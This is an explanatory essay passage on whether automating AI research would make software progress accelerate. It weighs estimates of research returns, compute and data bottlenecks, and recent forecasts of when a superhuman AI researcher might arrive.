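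Three months later the forecasters concluded that their model had been far too slow. METR had sent four researchers to Anthropic for 11 weeks, and on 5 November it reported that AI progress there was roughly twice as fast as before. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the baseline was March 2024 to October 2025, and METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

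Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. That is a larger effect than making every employee 1.7 times as productive, because researchers also need chips for their experiments, which AI doesn't supply. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. The speedup also put Anthropic five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, although in August AI's contribution to research had been the measure furthest behind the scenario.

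The forecasters then shifted their attention to the superhuman AI researcher, a later milestone than the automated coder. A company that had one would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They estimated its arrival in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, using only simulations that match a 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |
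| Straight-line extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolation of research uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extrapolation of automation levels reported by Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Exponential extrapolation of self-reported uplift | Mid-2028 |

The forecasters also used a toy model of Davidson's, which predicts superintelligence in around a year if software improvements alone can sustain an acceleration. All of them now thought that the superhuman researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group put the chance that AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

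The earliest date in the table deserves the least confidence. The forecasters got it by keeping only the simulations that matched METR's estimate, which were the extreme cases in a model that had just made a large error. When they also required a 1.2x acceleration in May 2026, the predicted date moved later. They had some ideas about why the model was wrong but reached no firm conclusion, so it's unclear whether the remaining simulations are right about what comes next.

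Outsiders cannot check much of the evidence for the acceleration. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported that Anthropic redacted the most important parts of METR's report, saying they could help competitors speed up their own research. The estimate also relies on scores from well-specified tests, and those scores may rise faster than AI's usefulness in ordinary work.

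There is some evidence that this is happening. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared such forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, and found that the tasks AI could complete there were much shorter than the forecasts implied. The length of task that AI could handle at OpenAI with an 80% success rate also grew much more slowly between June and October than either AI 2027 or METR's trend predicted. Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic, so his results don't directly contradict METR's finding. But they are a good reason not to assume that when test scores rise faster, the ability to do research rises equally fast.

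An earlier explainer by Karthik Tadepalli largely confirmed METR's findings, but he thought the forecasters had gone too far. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objected that the report concerns only the automation of AI research. An AI could surpass every human AI researcher and still lack the data to master other kinds of work, and the AI Futures Model largely assumes this won't be a problem. He also thought more compute for experiments was a likely cause of Anthropic's acceleration. If so, AI contributed less than METR guessed, and the 1.7-fold figure the forecasters used in their model was too high.

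Zvi Mowshowitz, who found METR's result unsurprising, also did not go as far as the new forecast. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but he would be surprised if, without a deliberate slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

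## Does automating AI research make progress accelerate?

Automating AI research would probably make it much faster at first, because a developer could run far more AI researchers than it could hire human ones. In the simplest model, whether progress would then keep accelerating depends on whether r, the returns to research, is above 1. Most published estimates of r for software are a little above 1, but the ranges around most of them extend below 1.

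Automating AI research could produce a very large initial jump in the amount of research labor. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that OpenAI's chips could do the work of about 20 million researchers. The leading companies now employ thousands. The chips can generate roughly 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day, and in one set of AI research tests, models used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, or one working day for a person. The estimate could be ten times too high or too low, and it assumes that AI as good as an expert would need no more computing power to run than today's models.

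### The condition on r

If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, the supply of research labour depends on algorithmic efficiency. When efficiency doubles, each AI researcher needs half as much computation, so the same chips can run twice as many. Labour is then proportional to efficiency, or L = kA for some constant k. Putting this into the idea production function gives

dA/dt = δ k^λ A^(1+λ−β)

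and dividing by A gives the growth rate:

(dA/dt)/A = δ k^λ A^(λ−β)

With a fixed human team, the exponent on A was −β, and AI labour adds λ to it. Each doubling of A now multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ because there are twice as many researchers, and divides it by 2^β because the next ideas are harder to find. Growth accelerates only if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r is greater than 1.

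The table shows how long successive doublings of algorithmic efficiency take, in years, if the first takes one year and λ is 1.

| Returns to research | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 31 |
| r = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| r = 2 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 2.8 |

In the top row, efficiency rises by the same amount every year, so each doubling takes twice as long as the last. In the middle row, growth is exponential. In the bottom row, growth is singular, with doubling times that shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into 3.4 years.

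Progress can still surge when r is below 1. If automation suddenly multiplies research labour by a thousand and r is 0.5, growth slows from then on, but efficiency still doubles about ten times before the pace falls back to its pre-automation level. If r is 0.8 instead, efficiency doubles about forty times, which might well be more than physical limits allow. So r matters less for the first few doublings than for later ones, provided that a thousand times as many researchers can all find useful work.

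Cunningham and colleagues generalise the condition to cover research that AI only partly automates. They add up the strengths of two feedback loops through which gains in algorithmic efficiency lead to further gains. One is the direct effect of past discoveries, with a strength of 1−β. The other runs through AI's contribution to research, and its strength is λ under full automation. Progress accelerates if the total is greater than 1. If β is 0.7 and λ is 0.9, full automation gives a total of 0.3 + 0.9, or 1.2. But if people still do much of the work, so that a 1% gain in efficiency adds only 0.5% to research labour, the second loop is half as strong and the total is 0.75. These strengths can change over time, so progress might accelerate for a while and then slow down.

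The weakest step in the derivation is the assumption that labour is proportional to A. This is reasonable if A measures how efficiently a given AI runs, since halving the compute each copy needs doubles the number that can run. But researchers usually measure how efficiently developers can train an AI of a given ability. Gains in training efficiency produce better AI researchers rather than more of them, and Chan and colleagues call it "potentially questionable" to assume that the two are interchangeable. Ord argues that such a model describes a labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion. He thinks it gives something like a lower bound, because the AI researchers could also work on making themselves more intelligent whenever that was more useful.

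### Ten times faster in 17 months

Chan and colleagues calculate how quickly progress could accelerate after full automation. The paper's 22 authors include Davidson, Eth, Korinek, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. They use a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, the averages of Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's 2025 central estimates for three areas of AI research. This makes λ−β equal to 0.39.

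Each doubling of algorithmic efficiency therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes about 76% as long. For the growth rate to rise tenfold, efficiency has to double log₂(10)/0.39 times, or about 8.5 times. Training efficiency currently doubles about every 4.5 months, so the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 3.4 and the third 2.6. To keep the sum simple, Chan and colleagues add up nine doublings:

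4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9)/(1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

An exact calculation for 8.5 doublings also gives about 17 months. By then, progress that takes a year at today's pace would take about five weeks. Under the same equation, infinitely many more doublings would take only another two months, so the example ends close to the point where the equation must fail.

A λ of 1.40 is hard to accept, because in Jones's model duplicated work keeps λ from exceeding 1. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, so each researcher becomes more productive as others join. This might happen in a small field where people learn from one another, but it is a strange assumption for millions of copies of an AI.

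The data don't require such a high λ. When research effort and efficiency both grow at steady rates, the ratio of those rates gives λ/β, but not λ or β separately. With Davidson's default λ of 0.7 and the same r, β is about 0.5, λ−β falls to about 0.2, and the tenfold acceleration takes 32 months instead of 17. So r determines whether progress accelerates but not how quickly, and the 17-month figure is much less well supported than the claim that r exceeds 1.

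### Estimates of r

Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated r for five kinds of software in 2024. Their best data, according to Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, came from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers estimate how much each improvement strengthens its play. The researchers converted each gain into the extra computation that would have had the same effect, and measured research effort by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes. This gave an r of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could easily be above 1.

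For computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical software, they had only an average rate of progress over several years and a count of the people publishing papers. They began with a broad range of possible values for r and updated it using that one rate. The median was above 1 in all four fields, but the result wasn't statistically significant in any of them. Epoch AI gives more weight to the chess estimate and doesn't consider the evidence for a software singularity strong.

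Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) used a similar method for AI. It compared how fast software was improving in several domains with how fast research inputs were growing, and estimated r at between 1 and 4. The table lists this range with others collected in Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), although the ranges are not all of the same statistical kind.

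| Estimate | Field | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several domains | none given | 1–4 |

The estimate for language models is the most relevant and the most favourable to acceleration. The agreement among the other estimates is weaker evidence than it appears, because several of them depend on computer vision and the same few people produced most of them.

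In 2020, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated a much lower r for the American economy as a whole, about 0.32, and Epoch AI's replication lowered it to 0.25. At 0.32, doubling cumulative research effort raises productivity by only about 25%. If AI research had returns that low and λ were 1, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency would take more than four times as long as the last, even if AI did all the research.

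Bloom and colleagues' better-known finding, that ideas are getting harder to find, shows that β is positive but not that r is below 1. Ideas for better chips have also become harder to find, yet r for chips is about 5 on Davidson's figures. That value isn't directly comparable with the software estimates, because it measures research input by spending, which covers equipment as well as people. Chan and colleagues want to know what happens when labour grows but the stock of chips doesn't, so they count only labour, which gives a lower r.

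### Why r is hard to measure

Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, but they disagree about both rates. Tadepalli measures research effort by the number of staff at leading AI laboratories, which has grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022. He found four measures of efficiency, and their growth rates give very different values of r.

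| Measure of efficiency | Growth per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Computation to run a model with a given score on science questions | 3.2 times | 1.36 |
| Computation to pretrain a language model of given quality | 2.7 times | 1.15 |
| Computation to recognise images with given accuracy | 2.5 times | 1.07 |
| Only those innovations that help equally at any scale | 1.1 times | 0.10 |

(The calculation uses continuously compounded rates, as Davidson's does.)

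The last row comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older kinds of models with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Innovations that work better in larger training runs contributed a factor of 2,700, and everything else contributed a factor of 2.6. Past estimates of r may therefore credit researchers with gains that depended on more chips. Chan and colleagues accept that this would make those estimates too high for a software intelligence explosion, in which the stock of chips is fixed. But 0.10 is probably too low, because today's training runs are large enough to benefit from many innovations that would have been useless in 2012.

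The estimate of r depends just as much on how research effort is measured. Research and engineering staff across the whole AI sector have grown by only about 23% a year. If their work contributes as much to progress as that of staff at the leading laboratories, Tadepalli's main estimate of efficiency growth implies an r of more than 4. If researchers' growing supply of computation for experiments also counts as effort, r is about 0.8. Studies that count paper authors have a similar problem, because researchers have to decide which neighbouring fields contributed. The periods also differ, since Tadepalli's staff figures start in late 2022 and the figures for running models cover only April 2024 to November 2025.

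Some errors probably make estimates of r too low. Most studies leave out improvements made after pretraining, including better tools for AI systems to use. They also treat a more capable AI as equivalent to a larger number of less capable ones. If no number of mediocre researchers can replace a brilliant one, better AI adds more to research than these studies estimate.

Even perfect historical data would have to be extrapolated a long way to cover automated AI research. Economists have tested the idea production function on technologies and economies that grew by a few percent a year, with research staffs that grew gradually. Nobody has observed what happens when the number of researchers rises a thousandfold and everyone works on the same problem. The safest conclusion is that r for AI software is probably not far from 1, but nobody knows whether it is above or below 1.

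### When AI can do only some of the research

The condition r > 1 assumes that AI already does everything. Tadepalli's model covers the period before that and drops the assumption that quantity can always make up for quality. The standard model implies, implausibly in Tadepalli's view, that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

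He divides research into many tasks. Capability, in his model, is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much research a given amount of computation produces on those tasks. An AI that learns to design experiments has gained capability. An AI that already wrote code and now writes it better, or at lower cost, has gained efficiency. As technology improves, both change by power laws:

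share of tasks only people can do = A^(−μ)

output per unit of computation = c A^η

A stands for AI technology in general. The exponent μ is how quickly AI takes over the remaining tasks, and η is how quickly it gets more productive at the tasks it already does. The tasks are poor substitutes for one another, meaning their elasticity of substitution, σ, is below 1.

Efficiency gains alone can't sustain an acceleration. If AI can do 80% of the tasks and never learns the rest, even unlimited AI labour raises research output only about 62-fold at Tadepalli's central value for σ, because people still have to do the other tasks. Davidson's automation formula has a ceiling of the same form, with a slightly different exponent.

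Greater AI capability alone can't make progress accelerate either. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 people and enough chips for the equivalent of 1,000 AI researchers. Teaching the AI more tasks lets the laboratory spread its labour more evenly across tasks, but the chips supply only 1,000 researchers' worth of work. The laboratory can never do more research than 2,000 researchers would, and a fixed workforce makes slower progress as ideas get harder to find.

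Acceleration therefore requires two kinds of returns to exceed 1:

efficiency returns = λη/β

capability returns = λμ/((1−σ)β)

The efficiency returns are the ordinary r, applied to the cost of running AI. The capability returns are the number of times the ceiling set by the human bottleneck doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The smaller of the two determines whether growth speeds up in the long run. AI doesn't have to automate all of the research for progress to accelerate. People's share of the tasks could fall from 20% to 10% to 5% and never reach zero, as long as it shrank fast enough.

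Tadepalli estimates the efficiency returns at 1.07, barely enough for progress to accelerate. He pools the four efficiency measures and gives half the weight to the cost of running models, and the result depends on that choice of weights. Leaving out the innovations that help equally at any scale would raise the estimate to about 1.26.

Nobody has a list of all AI research tasks, so he used METR's time horizon to estimate the capability returns. He assumed that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and no longer ones. He estimated from the time skilled people took on 96 of METR's test tasks that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the working hours that still require people. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of that growth to better algorithms and the rest to more computation. These figures give capability returns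 of 3.45, well above the threshold.

The capability estimate is less certain than that suggests. The 60% figure depends on only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, and none took longer than 18.5 hours, while a real research project can take months. If Tadepalli had fitted the curve to all tasks over one hour instead, each doubling would automate only about 30% of the remaining hours, and the capability returns would fall to 1.4. The returns also fall to about 1.4 if tasks can't replace one another at all. Either change alone leaves the returns above 1, but both together reduce them to about 0.5.

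Tadepalli drew all the inputs at random from plausible ranges 200,000 times. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws. Only the capability returns did in 37%, only the efficiency returns did in 7%, and neither did in the other 7%. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, since it depends on ranges that he chose to cover the published evidence. He is more confident that efficiency is the likely bottleneck, because the efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of the draws. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

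His model leaves out the computation researchers need for experiments, so progress could fail to accelerate even if both returns are above 1. It also treats AI that chooses research directions better than any human as merely more efficient at that task, which may understate how much such AI would matter.

### Picking the low apples

Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty's *An apple-picking model of AI R&D* (2026) puts the bottleneck in the opposite place. As Tadepalli describes it, possible improvements are like apples at different heights on a tree, and AI can pick them only up to a certain height. AI labour is abundant, so progress is limited by how high AI can reach rather than by the number of pickers.

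An early surge in progress after AI research is automated would be poor evidence that the acceleration could sustain itself. If research were a tree with 100 apples and AI could reach 60 of them, an unlimited crew of AI workers would pick those 60 almost at once, and progress that week would accelerate enormously. The acceleration would then stop, because more AI workers would not help. People would have to pick the higher apples until someone built an AI with a longer reach. If that AI could reach ten more apples, there would be another, smaller burst. Progress would keep accelerating only if the improvements from each burst extended AI's reach enough to make the next burst larger or quicker.

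The two models disagree about whether AI labour is scarce, but both could be right at different times. If 20 million AI researchers join 5,000 human ones, AI labour is plentiful, and the work that only people can do holds back research. With Tadepalli's central value for σ, people remain the tighter limit until AI can do about 96% of research tasks. If a company used nine-tenths of its AI labour to serve paying customers, that threshold would still be about 90%. The supply of AI labour, and therefore efficiency, becomes the tighter limit only after the threshold is passed.

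## Could a shortage of compute or data stop the acceleration?

A shortage of chips could stop a software intelligence explosion even if AI did all the research and r was well above 1. The condition that r exceeds 1 treats labour as the only input to research, but researchers also need chips, because testing most ideas in AI means training a model. A shortage of data could have a similar effect, because even a better algorithm needs good data to learn from.

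### How laboratories use their chips

Experiments and other exploratory work already use far more computation than the training runs that produce finished models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which about $500 million (10%) went to the final training runs of the models it released. Epoch AI took the total from press reports and based its figure for the final runs on what it would have cost to train OpenAI's new models on rented cloud computers. The remaining 90% covers basic research and the generation of artificial training data as well as experiments.

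Smaller companies can learn from the leaders' results, but they still need to run their own experiments. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI also use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs.

AI systems that do research also need the same chips as their experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding work had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues don't know the starting share, and think spending on such work is probably still low compared with spending on staff and experiments.

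No leading laboratory has a fixed stock of chips today. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. The objection matters if the acceleration is too fast for chip supply to keep up.

### How far can thinking replace experiments?

How badly a shortage would hurt depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and experimental compute, σ. Economists usually combine the two inputs like this:

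F = [γK^ρ + (1−γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

F is effective research effort, which replaces L in the idea production function. K is experimental compute, L is labour, and γ is the weight on compute. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

The table shows the factor by which research effort rises if the two inputs have equal weight, both start at 1, and only labour grows.

| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
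|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | no ceiling |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no ceiling |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of little more than two with ten times the labour, and by a factor of 133 with a thousand times. A laboratory that has only ever hired gradually could easily misjudge the effect of a thousandfold increase.

Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* examines ρ = −0.2, the value in the third row. It finds that, at this value, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AIs would speed up software progress only about 30 times. That limit is still high, since a year's progress at today's pace would take about 12 days. If r is 1, algorithmic efficiency would double five times before new ideas became so hard to find that progress slowed to its original pace. Those five doublings equal about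 three years of progress if efficiency would otherwise triple every year.

The ceiling may also be higher than that. The ratio of compute to researchers has changed by orders of magnitude over the history of AI, and if the two were poor substitutes, whichever was scarcer should already have become a hard limit. Davidson found this argument fairly compelling and took it as a reason to think that ρ is above −0.2. He thought it was weaker if researchers need experiments nearly as large as the leading models, rather than computation in general.

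*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) derives how the condition for a software intelligence explosion depends on σ. If σ is above 1, enough thinking can make up for missing experiments, and the condition is still r > 1. If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, so growth keeps accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as technology improves. But if ideas did get easier to find, a fixed team of people could have set off an explosion without any AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

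In the borderline case, σ = 1, an explosion is still possible, but the threshold that r must exceed rises to 1/(1−γ), where γ is now the elasticity of research effort with respect to compute. If companies buy their inputs in competitive markets, this elasticity equals compute's share of research spending. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, guess that the share is between 59% and 75%. If it is two-thirds, r must exceed 3, but their highest central estimate of r is 1.89, for language models.

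Tadepalli's central estimate of r, 1.07, would be too low to sustain the acceleration even if compute made up only a tenth of research spending, and the true share is almost certainly larger. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's expenses for 2025 totaled about $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for training models. Even if all the rest had gone to researchers, compute would have been 42% of research spending, and r would have to exceed 1.7. So even a mild dependence on experiments overturns much of the evidence for a software intelligence explosion.

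### What companies' spending reveals

In a passage that Davidson quotes, Epoch AI said it knew of no good estimate of how strongly insight and experiments depend on each other. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate this from how AI companies respond to prices. When computation gets cheaper relative to wages, a company that can easily replace people with computation will buy a lot more of it, while a company that can't will keep roughly the same mix of inputs.

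They collected data on DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, in each case up to 2024. This gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. (The periods they list add up to only 25.) Their first equation is

ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/p) + constant

where H is the number of employees, w is the wage and p is the price of a unit of computation. If wages double relative to the price of computation, a company with a σ of 2 quadruples its research compute per employee, while one with a σ of 0.5 raises it by 41%.

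This version gave a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, computation and labour would be very good substitutes, and adding many AI researchers could keep progress accelerating on fixed hardware if r is above 1.

The second version assumes that experiments must grow along with the leading models. A test on a model the size of GPT-2 might have been informative in 2019 but much less so in 2024. Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it could support, calculated as research compute divided by training compute. This lowered the estimate of σ to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

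The two versions disagree because, relative to wages, a FLOP became much cheaper while a near-frontier experiment became more expensive, since leading models grew so quickly. As FLOPs became cheaper, companies bought so many more that compute's share of spending grew, which looks as if they were substituting compute for labor. But if they spent a growing share of their money on experiments even as these became more expensive, they probably couldn't replace experiments with labor.

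The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that about nine times as much of OpenAI's compute that year went to other research as to final training runs, though the two ratios may differ partly because they define training differently. A constant ratio of any size would give the same estimates of σ, but if the ratio changed over the decade, both estimates could be wrong.

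This assumption is particularly damaging to the second version because it means that every company could run the same number of near-frontier experiments every year. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation. The second version explains 98% of the variation in the data, but this is poor evidence for it because much of the fit is built into the equation.

Whitfill and Wu describe their results as qualitatively similar under several checks. The first version gave 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards and 2.30 with data from DeepMind alone. But when they changed how they calculated the price of compute, it gave 0.89, which is below the threshold of 1, though not by enough to exclude 1. The second version stayed near or below zero throughout.

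Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive, partly because of the quality of the data. They also say it is unclear whether researchers need more experimental compute as training compute grows, which is where the two versions differ.

### Do experiments have to be large?

If small experiments predict the results of large ones well enough, a fixed stock of chips is much less of a constraint. Whitfill and Wu point out that someone who can predict the result of a full-size run from one a thousandth of the size can run a thousand times as many useful experiments. In their model, a constant level of this skill makes no difference in the long run. But AI might steadily improve at making these predictions and at choosing which experiments to run, so that the number of useful experiments grows while the number of chips stays fixed.

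Eth and Davidson also reply that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs themselves more efficient. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, this doesn't help, because when a new algorithm halves the computation needed for a given result, developers use the saving to train a better leading model, and a near-frontier experiment takes as much hardware as before. Which side is right depends on what the experiment is for. Each improvement reduces the compute needed to get a model of a certain ability, but not the compute needed to learn how an idea behaves in the largest runs.

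A σ of zero is hard to reconcile with history. If the number of near-frontier experiments stayed constant from 2014 to 2024 and extra staff were useless without more experiments, research effort would not have grown. Progress in algorithms should then have slowed as ideas got harder to find. There is no clear sign that it did, although measurements of algorithmic progress are too rough to exclude a modest slowdown. The true value probably lies between the two estimates, but that range runs from a strict bottleneck to almost none.

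### Experiments on research itself

Ho and Whitfill argue that researchers have learned most of what they can from theory and messy historical data, and should run experiments instead. A laboratory could randomly give some researchers more compute than others and compare how much they discover. It could also check how often ideas that work in small training runs still work in large ones. These tests would avoid the main weakness of Whitfill and Wu's data, which is that companies chose their own mix of people and chips for reasons outsiders can't see.

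Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying both the labour and compute each team receives. This would be expensive with human teams, so they propose using AI labour instead. The cheapest option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

The managers' answers would have to be implausibly precise to distinguish a high σ from a low one. With the equal weights used in the table above, doubling the number of researchers and nothing else raises research effort by 46% if σ is 2 and by 33% if σ is 0.5. An experiment with AI labour would be far more informative, because a laboratory can give one team a hundred times as much of it as another.

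Such experiments have limits too. Ho and Whitfill note that testing whether an idea works at the largest scale requires enough compute for a training run of that size, which restricts the work to a few companies. They also warn that the usual model allows any number of researchers to work in parallel, which implies that enough of them could make unlimited progress in five minutes. Real experiments take time, and some have to wait for the results of others.

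### Algorithms that need bigger computers

A shortage of training compute may hold back progress even if researchers can run all the experiments they want. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that most of the inventions they tested on small language models each made training less than twice as efficient. All the inventions together made training 7.9 times as efficient as with an LSTM, the transformer's predecessor, although multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times.

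These gains are tiny beside the 22,000-fold improvement that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. Gundlach and colleagues found a likely explanation when they trained transformers and LSTMs of several sizes. To reach a fairly low standard of text prediction, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer. At a higher standard it needed 29 times as much. They extended the trend to the scale of 2023, about 10^22 FLOP, and arrived at the following gains:

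| Source of the gain | Improvement at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| Switch from LSTMs to early transformers | 352 times |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7 times |
| Improvements that help equally at any scale | 2.6 times |
| Total | about 3,360 times |

The total comes from a revised version of the paper and is about half the earlier figure of 6,930. It still implies that efficiency grew 2.1-fold a year for developers who kept building larger models. For developers who trained only small models of about 10^16 FLOP, the gain over the whole period may have been 20-fold, less than the improvement in chips over a decade.

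Increasing compute can even make algorithms appear to improve when developers have had no new ideas. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each piece of text, are about twice as efficient as ordinary transformers at any size. If developers only trained larger and larger models of this kind, their algorithms would appear to improve by 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but not at all compared with ordinary transformers.

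*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports that the algorithms that help most in large runs also take the most compute to discover and validate. An AI researcher on fixed hardware might therefore pass over an algorithm as important as the transformer because it looked unremarkable in a small test.

The 352-fold figure is uncertain. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2023, and extrapolating across so many orders of magnitude turns a small error in the trend's slope into a large error in the estimate. Few people have studied how to scale LSTMs well, so better settings might shrink the gap. Gundlach and colleagues also stopped at 2023, before most of the progress in training models to reason. But the finding that the gap widens with scale is more reliable than the estimate of its size.

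Cunningham and colleagues' extreme rule, C = min(A, T) × T, shows how this could affect an acceleration. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 multiplies capability by ten, but raising it further adds nothing. If AI researchers had already raised A far beyond 100 and T then doubled, capability would quadruple, because the extra compute would also make some of the unused algorithms useful.

They also reply to their own example. Developers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because they expected large runs. They had little reason to look for an algorithm that would help only on a computer they couldn't afford, or to perfect training at a size they were about to leave behind. If compute had stopped growing, they might have looked for ways to make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories do to some extent today. AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have the same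 incentive.

This is a good reason not to treat the 2.6-fold gain from scale-independent improvements as the most that research on fixed hardware could achieve. But it doesn't show that many such improvements exist, and historical data can't show it either, because compute grew throughout the period.

### Is algorithmic progress mostly data progress?

When a developer filters out bad web pages or pays experts to write better examples, a model can reach the same score with less computation. The usual measurements count this as a gain in algorithmic efficiency, even if the algorithm hasn't changed. Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that "most algorithmic progress is data progress", in a post that Cunningham and colleagues cite among the best evidence against acceleration. If he is right, part of the gain credited to clever ideas came from better data, and adding more AI researchers might not produce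 more of it.

The evidence on pretraining only partly supports his claim. Gundlach and colleagues did no experiments on datasets, but they cite a large comparison in which most of the older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency. The creators of a newer dataset claimed a tenfold gain. These effects are large compared with those of most changes in algorithms, but small compared with the total gain since 2012. Data could still account for part of the 6.5-fold difference between Gundlach and colleagues' total and Ho and colleagues' total, and newer datasets may matter more.

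Ho and colleagues concluded that most algorithmic progress lets a model learn more from the same text. If so, the acceleration could relieve a shortage of data by producing better algorithms. Ho and Whitfill treat the question as open enough to deserve experiments, and say that if data quality plays a large role, a software intelligence explosion could be less likely.

A shortage of data would matter less if AI could produce the data itself. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering pretraining text is probably a one-time gain, since a developer can throw out the bad pages only once. Data for later training looks easier to expand. Developers are only beginning to learn how to build good environments for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a score, and AI could help design them. In programming or mathematics, where a computer can check many of the answers,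 producing more data would mainly take computation, so it would compete with other uses of the same chips.

Other kinds of data depend on things that more AI researchers can't speed up, such as a patient's response to a treatment or a customer's reaction to a product. A shortage of such data needn't stop an acceleration, because AI research is mostly code and measurable results. Cunningham and colleagues model this by separating the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that raise economic output. In their model, the narrow capabilities can accelerate without the broad ones, leaving a laboratory with extraordinarily good AI researchers and much slower progress in everything else.

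## How fast and how far could an acceleration go?

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) gives a probability of about 60% that, once AI can do all of a company's AI research, better software alone will bring more than three years of AI progress in less than a year. It gives about 20% to more than ten years of progress in under a year. In 2023 Davidson expected superintelligence within a year of AGI, but he only guessed how far the improvement would go before it slowed. The newer paper, published by Forethought, the research organisation where Davidson now works, simulates both the speed and the extent of the improvement.

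### Three years of progress in one

The simulation holds the stock of chips fixed and begins when a company can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. Its results depend mainly on three inputs: how much faster software progress becomes on the first day, the returns to research (r), and how far software can improve before it reaches a ceiling. Davidson and Houlden gave each input a range and ran the model many times with values drawn at random from those ranges.

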